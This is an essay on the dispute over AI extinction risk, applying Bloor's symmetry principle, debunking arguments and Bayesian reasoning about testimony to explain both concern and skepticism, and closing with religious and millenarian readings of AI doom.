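# Explaining Concern and Skepticism about AI Risk by the Same Kinds of Causes

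## The camps in the AI risk dispute and the idea of explaining both alike

AI risk concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence carries a serious chance of catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that this danger deserves priority now. AI risk skepticism is doubt or dismissal of that belief. Skeptics may think the danger is remote, exaggerated, or a distraction from something more pressing. The two sides argue about each other as well as the technology. Critics of the concerned have attributed their fear to a substitute religion, an ideology, a wealthy donor, or the habits of a close-knit community. Researchers and executives who dismiss the danger also have careers, employers, political loyalties, and professional memories that may have shaped their views.

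By the autumn of 2026 the dispute had reached national politics. According to the Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, after a run of safety incidents and resignations at the large AI companies, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to pace its development, and President Donald Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasted Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out humanity with the view of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that this is nonsense. US policy is closer to Huang's view. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation and has preferred a voluntary scheme, in which intelligence agencies examine the most advanced models before release, to an industry-wide mandate.

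### Who disagrees with whom

People concerned about AI risk include safety researchers, some leaders of AI laboratories and some eminent academics. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, told TVW that if humanity builds superintelligent AI with its current methods, "it would go catastrophically wrong". His colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have put the odds at 99.5% and "above 95 percent" respectively, according to a Vox essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. Both want all work on superintelligence to stop. Amodei shares the fear and runs a company that builds AI systems. The academics include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, for their work on AI.

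Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who is concerned about AI risk, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Most of the researchers were academics with no company affiliation, and more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Scher, apparently referring to the same survey, described the median view as about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". That overstates the result, because the survey also counted outcomes in which people survive but lose power. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that concern is confined to a small group.

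The skeptics fall into three groups that share little beyond their conclusion. One group, the industry optimists, consists of company leaders, investors and advocates who think AI's benefits far outweigh its dangers and who resist restrictions. Marc Andreessen is a clear example. In a 2023 essay published by his venture capital firm, a16z, he compared the drive for AI regulation to the alliance of "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", the economist Bruce Yandle's terms for the sincere believers who call for a rule and the businesses that quietly profit from it.

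Research skeptics are AI and machine learning researchers who think catastrophic risk is remote or overstated. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was chief AI scientist at Meta. He thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, but TVW quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because people will get most of what they read and hear through AI.

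Present-harm critics are scholars and campaigners who argue that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harms AI does today. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, criticized Hinton on these grounds when he began to speak publicly about the dangers of AI. She listed discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography, and told Fortune (2023) that he was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off". She also complained that Hinton had spent a decade in a position of power at Google without speaking out.

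Public discussion often sorts all of these people into two camps. The Vox essay describes a "doomer" worldview and a "normalist" one, which holds that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet and that society can adapt to it with safety research and the right regulation. The essay compares switching between the two views to seeing the same drawing as a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. This describes well what it feels like to read Yudkowsky and his critics in turn, but the two camps leave out many people.

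One of them is Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who spent almost 20 years in investment banking and private equity. He debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, and he sees a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050. But he puts the chance of doom by that date at "literally zero", because he thinks that competition, and the need to find a payer for each new data center, will stop any single AI from taking control. LeCun is similarly calm, but he starts from nearly the opposite premise. In a 2023 exchange that VentureBeat reported, he said that one of the mistakes of worried technology leaders was to think superhuman AI is "just around the corner". Proof of fast progress ought to trouble LeCun, but not Narayanan, who already expects it.

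Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, divided the field differently, into "doomsayers", "reformers" (roughly the present-harm critics) and "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China. They gave research skeptics no category of their own. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*) is hard to place in any scheme. He has doubted AI doom scenarios in print since 2018, but he became known as a scholar of mind and language, not as an AI researcher, an investor or a campaigner on present harms.

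Dividing people into two camps does little harm when the question is only whether they think the chance of catastrophe is serious enough to deserve priority now. It misleads when the question is why they think so. For example, a stake in an AI company might help explain an executive's calm, but it cannot explain the skepticism of Mitchell, whom Google forced out. "Both sides" is therefore a fair phrase for concern and skepticism in general, but the three groups of skeptics need separate names when a cause applies to only one of them.

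### Reasons and causes

A reason for a belief is something that counts in favour of its being true, while a cause is whatever led a person to hold it. Suppose a man tells his friends that the restaurant on the corner is the best in town because of its fish, and his brother says he thinks so because he is married to the owner. The man has given a reason and his brother has given a cause, and both may be right. The fish may be excellent, even if the man might never have tasted it had he married someone else. His friends would still have to eat there to find out whether the fish is good. The brother has given a causal explanation of the belief, which is an account of how someone came to hold it, as distinct from the reasons he gives for it.

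Sometimes the evidence for a belief is also its cause. If the man formed his opinion by tasting the fish, and would give it up if the cooking got worse, the philosopher Crispin Sartwell would call his belief evidence-sensitive (*Anti-Social Epistemology*, 2015). If the cooking had no part in forming his opinion, Sartwell would call it evidence-arbitrary. He thinks evidence-sensitive beliefs are more likely to be true. The origin of a belief can therefore matter to its credibility, but how much it matters is disputed in the debate over debunking arguments, which hold that a belief loses support when its cause has no connection with its truth.

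Participants in the AI dispute shift from criticizing people's reasons to describing the causes of their beliefs, often within a sentence. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Pinker complains that people who fear AI begin with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". Anyone can check this complaint about reasons by writing out the assumptions. But he also says that these people share a bad habit, "not to mention membership", with parts of two communities: the rationalists, a subculture that Yudkowsky founded, and effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good by careful reasoning about evidence. Membership is a cause, and examining the assumptions cannot confirm or refute it. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) marks the shift by announcing it beforehand.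 He answers Pinker's arguments one by one, having said that he will then move on to "directly impugning your honor".

### The symmetry requirement

David Bloor, a philosopher of science at the University of Edinburgh, set out the symmetry requirement in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Under it, an explanation of why people hold their beliefs should use the same kinds of causes for beliefs the explainer considers true as for those the explainer considers false. The requirement does not imply that all beliefs are equally good. Bloor told François Briatte (2007), in *Interview with David Bloor*, that critics had misread a call for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs as a claim that they are equally valid. He said the requirement in fact presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false.

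Bloor and his colleague Barry Barnes restated the idea in 1982 as an "equivalence" postulate. It holds that all beliefs are, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, "on a par with respect to the causes of their credibility". The rule has puzzled readers, including Brigitte Nerlich (2021), who wrote on a University of Nottingham blog that she had never quite understood it.

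Explaining both camps alike goes against the view of the philosopher Larry Laudan, who held that the sociology of knowledge may be used to explain a belief only when the belief's rational merits cannot explain it. On Laudan's view, a writer who is sure that the concerned are wrong will look for a religion or a donor behind their fear and say that the skeptics only looked at the facts, while a writer who is sure that the skeptics are wrong will do the reverse. Both writers have decided who is mistaken, which is the question in dispute, before explaining anything.

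Karyn Freedman (2005) raises a serious objection to the symmetry principle in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*. ("Strong Programme" was Bloor's name for his approach.) People sometimes hold a belief because it meets standards of good evidence to which they are committed, and Freedman asks whether such a commitment can be the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. She would replace the symmetry principle with a finer sorting of causes. For the AI dispute, it may be enough to include persuasion by good evidence among the causes and look for it on both sides.

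Yudkowsky, for example, at first wanted to hasten superintelligent AI but, according to the Vox essay, turned against it after studying AI more closely. The difficulty of controlling such a system may have changed his mind. Critics of the start-up Mechanize tell its founders that their work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that these critics offer no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites them. The founders have an obvious interest in their own company, but the case against them may also be badly made.

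### The kinds of causes

Besides the evidence, several kinds of causes could be at work in either camp:

- Religion: a secular faith, or the old expectation that the world is about to end or to become perfect.
- Ideology: a shared set of ideas and values, which in the critical sense of the word also serves some group's power.
- Community and training: the friends, teachers and colleagues from whom people learn what counts as a good question and a respectable answer.
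- Careers and company interests: salaries, shares, status and the wish to go on doing the work.
- Funders: the donors and firms that pay for institutes, campaigns and research.
- Memory: what older researchers recall of the AI winters, when money and reputation collapsed after AI had promised too much.
- Cognitive bias: habits of mind that make a danger feel nearer or farther off than it is.
- Politics and worldview: party, nation, and trust or distrust of markets, governments and technology.

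People already use many of these explanations, usually against only one camp. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, blames effective altruism for the alarm about AI and says its adherents want to take control of the technology from ordinary Americans, according to the Free Press Journal. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has made a similar attack, which critics call a distraction from growing public concern. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI and a present-harm critic, takes a quite different position. She argued that technology companies use the fear of rogue machines to escape responsibility, in a debate that seemorerocks describes in *Roman Yampolskiy Loses It With AI Expert*.

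Schneier and Sanders went further than most by assigning motives to every faction they described, but the kind of motive varies with their sympathies. They attributed the doomsayers' views to inventors' attachment to their own creations and the influence of effective altruism, and the warriors' views to either money or genuine worry about national security. They say they agree with the reformers, whom they describe as often moved by "insight" into what algorithmic oppression feels like, which is also a cause but one that gives the reformers a better view of the truth.

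Writers have used money to explain both concern and optimism about AI. Andreessen wrote of people who are "paid to be doomers". The technology blog Disconnect observed that optimism about AI would also raise the value of AI companies in which Andreessen had an interest. In 2026 LeCun told the news site Axios not to listen to chief executives, who "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Fortune 2026). He was talking mainly about forecasts of job losses but also mentioned the fear of extinction. In 2023 he had granted that some technology leaders were genuinely worried, and attributed their error to a "superiority complex". Alexander rejects the corporate explanation of concern, partly because experts outside the big companies are just as worried and partly because the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Andreessen conceded,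 in the essay that a16z published, that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives".

Some people say that a safety researcher who lives on grants believes in AI risk because her funder does. Others say that a scientist at an AI company denies the risk because his employer profits from AI. The two explanations have the same form and need the same kind of evidence, and both could be true. Most people who offer one do not consider the other.

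## When the cause of a belief counts against it

Suppose the safety researcher believes in AI risk because of her funder, and the company scientist denies it because of his employer. He denies exactly what she asserts, so one of them must be right, even though that person's belief has a bad cause. Finding the cause of a belief therefore does not refute it. Philosophers disagree about what it does achieve, and most of them have worked on examples from ethics, religion and philosophy itself.

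### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

The writer C. S. Lewis named a bad habit of argument after Ezekiel Bulver, a character he invented. Bulverism, as SuperSummary's *God in the Dock* explains it, is assuming that an opponent is wrong and attacking his motives instead of his argument. Lewis read his essay on it to the Oxford Socratic Club, and The Socratic Digest printed it in June 1944. Meynell (2020), in *Echoes from Eternity 10. Introducing Ezekiel Bulver by C. S. Lewis*, says Lewis wrote the essay in 1941 and thinks Bulverism is more common than ever in an age of "tweet-shaming".

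Once someone has shown that an argument fails, it is reasonable to ask why clever people accepted it. Writers skip that first step when they call the fear of AI a substitute religion, or attribute LeCun's calm about AI to his years on Meta's payroll, without first finding something wrong with the arguments for those views.

Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that can cause self-loathing. Some have suggested that his ideas about alienation came from the disease. Kahane thinks this would be an absurd reason to doubt those ideas. Anyone who wants to reject them has to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave.

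He accepts that a belief's origins can matter. If a woman's belief came from a coin flip, it is unjustified, because the coin has no connection with the truth. She may not be at fault while she doesn't know how she formed the belief, but once she finds out, she can no longer reasonably keep it. Philosophers call this discovery an undermining defeater, meaning that it removes the support for a belief without giving evidence that the belief is false.

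### The debunking argument

Kahane sets out the general form of such arguments in two premises and a conclusion. With a qualification added at the end, it runs:

- Causal premise: cause C produced this person's belief.
- Epistemic premise: C does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the belief is unsupported, unless it has independent support.

Roughly, a process tracks the truth if it would have tended to produce a different belief if the facts had been different. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does. Her admiration doesn't track the truth, because she would have admired the opposite just as much.

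The causal premise is hard to establish because every belief has some accidental causes that don't discredit it. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this doesn't discredit his belief. Kahane therefore requires that the bad cause exclude any good one. If a student goes to a course on AI safety because a friend invites her, and changes her mind after reading the arguments there, the invitation is like Einstein's lack of musical talent. The order of events also matters, since a grant to someone who was already worried did not cause the worry.

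People may also find good reasons for a belief after they form it. Marx's illness might have prompted him to look for reasons, and sound ones might then have sustained his view. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalization, in which the bad cause also shapes the reasons. Both are possible in the AI dispute. A machine learning researcher might first dismiss the danger because his colleagues laugh at it, then read the literature and find a real gap in the argument for concern. His view would then no longer depend on their laughter. But if he read only until he found something to object to, his view might still depend on it.

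A cause that sounds damaging may still track the truth. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because one remembers that its name is Owen. The memory is both cause and reason, as tasting the fish would be in the restaurant example. "You only think so because you work at an AI company" might mean that the employee wants to protect a salary, or that the employee has watched the systems at work. Most people believe what they do about chemistry because reliable teachers told them.

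A careless epistemic premise also discredits too many beliefs. Philosophers such as Peter Singer have argued that evolution discredits particular moral intuitions because natural selection favours survival, not moral truth. Kahane objects that a parallel argument threatens all our beliefs about value, including the ones the debunker wants to keep. A critic who dismisses concern about AI risk because people learned it from their friends has the same problem if the critic also learned some beliefs from friends.

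Kahane says a successful debunking argument can show that someone is not justified in believing a claim, but cannot on its own show that the claim is false. The person's stated reasons may still be good ones, even if they are not why he believes it. Debunking weakens a belief most when no further reasons are available, which Kahane thinks often happens in ethics, where people finally have to rely on intuition. Something similar may be true of the numbers in the AI dispute. Yudkowsky's 99.5% and Narayanan's "literally zero" both rest partly on arguments that anyone can examine, but getting from those arguments to an exact figure is largely a matter of judgement, and if something has distorted that judgement, little else supports the figure.

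### Which influences should worry us

Accidents of upbringing and schooling shape nearly everything people believe, so their influence alone cannot make a belief irrational. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, tries to identify the serious cases. She calls an influence on a belief irrelevant when it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main case comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while Harvard students tended to reject it, though both knew the same arguments. He accepted it, and suspected that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

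The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have told Cohen not to worry. Cohen either has good reasons or he does not, and if he does, he can consider himself lucky that his education led him to them. Vavova responds with a hypothetical experiment. You watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of ill, elderly patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that the video shown to half the participants contained subliminal cues, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. They will not tell you which half you were in.

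It would be foolish to reply that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the lucky half, because that assumes what the letter has put in doubt. Vavova draws from this the rule that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if neither it nor the person's assessment of it relies on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. By this rule, Cohen ought to have been less sure, because he regarded the two universities as equally good places to learn philosophy. If he had known that Harvard's professors were charismatic enough to win students over and that Oxford's were dull, he could have kept his view.

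Two equally able students might read the same papers on AI risk, then join different groups. One joins a safety institute and becomes concerned, and the other joins a machine learning laboratory and becomes a skeptic. Neither can reassure themselves by saying that their colleagues are right about AI. But the concerned student can point out that her colleagues have spent years on this question, and the skeptic can say that his colleagues build the systems and know how they fail. Vavova allows independent grounds like these because they don't take for granted an answer about catastrophe. If the students weigh these grounds and still think the two groups are about equally well placed to judge the risk, both should become less confident.

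Vavova rejects a stricter rule, under which people must lower their confidence unless they can independently prove that they are reliable. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once, so it leads to doubt about everything. So telling a safety researcher that she cannot prove her community has not misled her gives her no reason to change her mind, but showing her that people in her position tend to go wrong would.

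White is more doubtful that the causes of a belief pose a special problem. He thinks what should trouble Cohen is that capable philosophers at Harvard disagreed with him. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed an entire country, its citizens would have reason to doubt their beliefs even though no one disagreed with them. If White is right, each AI camp's explanations of the other add little to the well-known fact that researchers as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree about the danger.

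### What a person's word is worth

A short calculation makes the idea of tracking the truth more precise. Odds are another way of writing a probability: a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. When new evidence arrives, the rule for updating is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a claim before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the danger from AI is real, and the evidence is that someone from a certain group has voiced concern about that danger or dismissed it.

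Suppose the danger has a 10% probability of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. If 90% of a funder's grantees would voice concern whether or not the danger were real, the likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing a grantee voice concern leaves the odds unchanged. Now suppose that 20% of an AI company's staff would voice concern if the danger were real, but only 5% if it were not. The ratio is 4, so hearing a staff member voice concern raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The table extends the calculation to people who dismiss the danger. All the figures are invented.

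| Speaker | What the speaker does | Share who would do so if the danger is real | Share who would do so if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's grantee | Voices concern | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| Company employee | Voices concern | 20% | 5% | 4 | 31% |
| Company employee | Does not voice concern | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 9% |
| Industry lobbyist | Dismisses the danger | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
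| University researcher | Dismisses the danger | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 5% |

When the grantee and the lobbyist take the side expected of them, they give a listener no information about AI, but they also give no evidence for the other side. Someone who becomes less worried on learning that the worriers depend on a grant has made a mistake. That reaction would be justified only if grantees were more likely to voice concern when there was no danger than when there was.

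The company staff are under pressure too, since in this example four in five would keep quiet even if the danger were real. Their concern still counts for a good deal, because they are four times as likely to voice it if the danger is real as if it is not. So a strong incentive makes a person's statement worthless as evidence only if the person is equally likely to make it whatever the facts are.

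Testimony against one's own interest is usually especially valuable, but not always. If exactly 90% of grantees would voice concern whether or not the danger were real, then neither concern nor dissent from a grantee is evidence about the danger. Suppose instead that 95% would voice concern if the danger were real and 85% if it were not. A grantee's concern then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which is almost no evidence, while a grantee's dissent has a ratio of 5/15, or one third, which would lower a 10% probability of danger to less than 4%.

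The number of people who agree matters only if they reached their views separately. If two company employees each worked it out alone, their agreement would multiply the odds by 4 × 4, or 16, enough to turn a 10% chance into 64%. If one had simply adopted the other's opinion, the factor would be no more than 4. Agreement within a profession may also reflect only who stayed in it. Kahane reports the philosopher Tim Mulgan's point that nearly all professional philosophers find a famous thought experiment in ethics decisive, but many undergraduates do not, and few of those undergraduates become philosophers.

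### Four tests for a causal explanation

Nobody knows the true percentages, because nobody can observe the same people in a world where AI is dangerous and in one where it is not. But the premises of the debunking argument suggest what to look for instead. Anyone who says that a cause produced a belief should be able to show that it was there, that it pushes people towards this belief, and that it sets them apart from others who do not share the belief. Anyone who says that the cause does not track the truth should be able to show that it would have had the same effect whatever the evidence. That gives four questions:

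1. Is the cause present?
2. Does it predict this belief rather than its opposite?
3. Is it commoner here than among comparable people who disagree?
4. Does it work regardless of the evidence?

Many explanations fail to show that the proposed cause was present. Kahane complains that writers in the humanities and social sciences make a surprising guess about where a view came from and then treat it as established. One such guess is that Marx's views came from his skin disease.

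Other explanations identify a real cause that could push either way. An inventor's attachment to his creation, which Schneier and Sanders blamed for the doomsayers' fears, might equally lead him to think it harmless. Cohen's discovery was so uncomfortable because the Harvard students who disagreed with him were just like him except for where they had studied. A similar comparison weakens the simplest version of the argument from money. Amodei and Andreessen both have a stake in AI companies, so money alone cannot explain why one is alarmed and the other is not.

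To find out whether a cause produces a belief regardless of the evidence, one can look at whether people change their minds when the evidence changes. Unlike the doting mother, someone who names in advance a result that would change his mind, and then does change it when that result occurs, is responding to evidence. If an explanation passes all four tests, the person's conviction gives others no reason to think the belief is true, but any arguments he has given can still be examined.

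### Andrew Ng on the psychology of AI doom

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who is skeptical of AI risk and founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave an unusually full list of motives for raising alarm about AI in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that companies that train large models have pushed governments to heavily regulate their competitors, including those that release their models openly. He also wrote that entrepreneurs impress investors by suggesting that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot, and that alarm gets attention and lets a company or a legislator pose as a saviour. New rules, he added, create business for firms that help others comply, and he pointed to a conflict of interest of this kind in a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California.

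Ng also said that he had watched people give mild warnings, win praise for them and become more alarmist. Some of them then continue because of commitment and consistency bias, the feeling that one must stick to what one has already said.

These motives differ in whether they predict alarm rather than calm. A wish to burden competitors with rules favours alarm. A wish for attention or investors' money does not clearly do so, because promises of enormous wealth from AI also attract both. The wish to be consistent would make skeptics stick to old reassurances as much as it would make worriers stick to old warnings. Ng did not compare alarmed and calm people on any of these points, and his evidence for the growth of alarm is his own observation.

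After giving his list, Ng advised readers not to rely on it. He said a particular person's motives are hard to guess, so in policy debates he usually argues about what a measure would do, such as whether it would stifle open-source software. He finds motives useful for sympathizing with people and predicting their behaviour. He encouraged people to declare their own, and said he strongly favours the AI community and open source. This is good advice, though Ng does not follow it in the letter. He began by describing the feared scenarios as owing more to science fiction than to science, then explained why people believe in them, which is the order Lewis complained about.

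Optimists about AI's progress have used the same method on doubters. In Big Think, Louis Rosenberg, chief executive of Unanimous AI, compared a rise in "AI denialism" to the first stage of grief, arguing that people deny what AI can do because they are afraid of losing their place as the most intelligent beings. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens objected that this confuses denial, an ordinary reaction to bad news, with denialism, the rejection of established facts despite overwhelming proof. He argued that most critics of AI reject no such facts, and called the label a case of poisoning the well, which means turning an audience against people before it has heard them.

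Rosenberg applied his label to people who doubt AI's abilities, many of whom have no view about catastrophe. But the same objection applies to calling a risk skeptic a "denier", or to calling someone a "doomer" instead of replying to them. Stevens has commitments of his own that might explain why he dislikes Rosenberg's theory. His publisher is a centre of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and the centre asks for donations in the name of "human exceptionalism". Those commitments don't affect the distinction between denial and denialism, which a reader can check in a dictionary.

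### Judging the arguments alone

The alternative is to ignore who holds a view and examine the case for it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the skeptics' case in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*. They observe that skepticism gets a great deal of media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment, and they reconstruct and assess three common skeptical arguments, which they call the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

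The Distraction Argument, which present-harm critics make, shows the advantage of this approach. Among the critics of the fear of extinction whom Swoboda and colleagues name are Timnit Gebru, who left Google after a dispute over a paper critical of large language models, and Nick Clegg, a former head of global affairs at Meta. Their interests are nearly opposite. If both make the Distraction Argument, explaining it by their motives will require two separate accounts, but the argument is equally strong or weak in both cases. One can also see, without knowing anything about either of them, that the argument concerns priorities, and that a danger can distract from other problems and still be real.

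### When people must take someone's word

Few people can judge by the arguments alone. A voter or legislator cannot easily assess a dispute about how machine learning systems generalize, and has to decide whom to believe. A speaker's interests are ordinary evidence for that decision. If a man praises his wife's restaurant, his friends can take his recommendation with some caution without having to refute it.

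Vavova's account supports this. In one of her examples, a layperson thinks that the dinosaur Barosaurus was small and then learns that the world's experts think it was huge. He should change his mind, even if he happened to be right, and even though what he learned was about the experts and not the dinosaur. If people's expertise can be a good reason to trust them more, their shares and salaries can be a reason to trust them less. Sometimes outsiders have nothing else to go on. When a company reports what its unreleased model did in a private test, they have no argument to examine and can only ask how far to trust the company.

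The discount applies only to a person's word, and an interested person can still publish reasoning that someone without a stake can check. It also applies in both directions, so a voter who discounts the grantee's word should also discount the lobbyist's. Ng's warning that motives are hard to guess applies more to some causes than others. Shareholdings, salaries and grants often leave records, so a voter may be able to check for them. Vanity, or a longing for the end of the world, is much harder to document, and a voter who discounts someone's word on that ground is usually guessing.

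## Religion and millenarianism as explanations

Some critics of AI risk concern think they see in it a longing for the end of the world, though such a longing is hard to document. Some call the concern millenarian, meaning that it expects an imminent and total transformation that will save or destroy the world. Others call it a secular religion, a body of belief and practice that serves the functions of a religion without a god.

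A critic who calls concern about AI risk religious may mean that the story of a superintelligence ending human history has the same structure as the Book of Revelation. The critic may instead mean that the people who tell this story inherited it from Jewish and Christian teaching, or that people believe it because it fills a religious need or because a religious upbringing prepared them for it.

Claims about a belief's resemblance to religion, its descent from religion, and a person's motive for holding it are separate. Resemblance doesn't show how anyone came to hold the belief, and descent shows at most how the idea came to be available. Thursday is named after the god Thor, but people who arrange a meeting for Thursday are not worshipping him. Only the claim about motive is a causal explanation of a person's belief.

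### Geraci on the optimists

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared hopeful views of AI with apocalyptic religion well before the current dispute. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular science books about robotics and AI: alienation in the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that humans will receive purified bodies to live in it.

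Geraci's main examples were Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry by Susannah Crockford in a dictionary of apocalyptic movements, Moravec predicted in 1988 that the whole universe would become a thinking entity. Kurzweil expects a "singularity" by about 2045, when machines will improve themselves ever faster and humans will merge with them. Geraci also noted that the two differ from ancient apocalyptic writers, who thought the present order was evil. Moravec and Kurzweil think it merely ignorant and inadequate, and they rely on evolution instead of God to replace it.

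In a later book, excerpted in ThePrint as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, Geraci also says that the salvation promised by science and technology "has its roots in Christian theology". He describes the advocates of apocalyptic AI as frustrated by the limits of bodily life, which suggests a motive for their belief. People who dread death have a reason to hope that Kurzweil is right. The same dread might make them more alert to the threat of extinction, but it would hardly make them want to believe in it.

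### The same explanation applied to the fearful

Later writers applied the comparison to people who fear AI. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) lists six stages of a typical millenarian story: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, rescue by a higher power, and utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the tribulation, a superintelligence that does not share human values threatens everyone, and the researchers who learn to control it are the saviours. Thelot infers from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

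That inference assumes, without evidence, that the resemblance reveals people's motives and that those motives are grounds for dismissing their concern. The AI story also combines views held by different people. Its beginning and end, in which technology frees people from their bodies, come from optimists like Kurzweil, while its danger comes from pessimists like Yudkowsky. Thelot says that in both Revelation and the AI story the cataclysm is "necessary for the arrival of paradise", but Yudkowsky expects no paradise to follow it.

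Thelot has a better argument, based on the track record of such predictions. Wikipedia lists more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, all of which have failed or are still to come. This gives people a reason to start with a low probability when they hear a new prediction of the end, whatever caused the prediction. But most of the listed predictions came from religious teaching rather than from any account of how the disaster would happen. And a correct prediction of human extinction could never appear on the list as a success.

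Marc Andreessen made a harsher charge in the spring of 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the home of OpenAI head Sam Altman. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reports that the man police arrested had cited Yudkowsky's influence, and that Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence. Yudkowsky and most other AI safety advocates had condemned the attack.

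The philosopher Émile Torres thinks that Andreessen belongs to the same religion as the people he attacked. Torres told Religion News Service that fearful "doomers" and "accelerationists", who want AI to advance without restriction, share one secular religion but have a "clash of eschatologies", or doctrines about humanity's final fate. In Torres's view, both sides hope that AI will help humanity remake itself and colonize the universe, but they disagree about whether it is safe to start now. Torres and Timnit Gebru call this bundle of ideologies TESCREAL. Torres compares the singularity to the Rapture, the AI apocalypse to the final judgment, and the freezing of dead bodies to resurrection.

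Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects that Andreessen expects AI to transform the world as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. Brennan thinks this disagreement is too large to be a quarrel within one faith, but concedes some overlap between the two sides. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, complains that Torres and Gebru ignore many other strands in the history of AI.

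Torres treats doomers and accelerationists alike, as members of one religion, which is unusual in this dispute. But belonging to the same religion cannot explain why some members are afraid of AI and others are not. Torres also cannot mean the explanation as a reason to feel safe, because Torres believes that any attempt to build the future these people want will end in human extinction.

### Cohn's five marks

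The historian Norman Cohn's definition of millenarianism makes the claim of resemblance easier to check. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, a study of movements among the poor of medieval Europe, Cohn (1957) wrote that millenarian groups always picture salvation as collective (the faithful enjoy it together), terrestrial (it happens on earth), imminent (it arrives soon and suddenly), total (it makes life perfect, not merely better) and miraculous (supernatural agencies bring it about or help to).

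The table applies these marks to four views of AI: Yudkowsky's forecast of doom, Kurzweil's singularity, Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the view of AI as normal technology, which the Vox essay called "normalist". The manifesto declares that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff".

| Cohn's mark | Yudkowsky's AI doom | Kurzweil's singularity | Andreessen's manifesto | AI as normal technology |
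|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Partly: everyone shares one fate, but nobody is saved | Yes: humanity merges with machines | Partly: everyone gains, believers or not | No: some groups gain and others lose |
| Terrestrial | Yes | Yes, before it spreads through the universe | Yes | Yes |
| Imminent | Yes, if superintelligence is near | Yes: about 2045 | Partly: a "takeoff" is near | No: change is gradual |
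| Total | Yes as destruction, no as perfection | Yes: an end to illness and death | No: Andreessen disclaims utopia | No |
| Miraculous | Only if a superintelligence counts as supernatural | Only if evolution counts as supernatural | No: markets and technology do the work | No |

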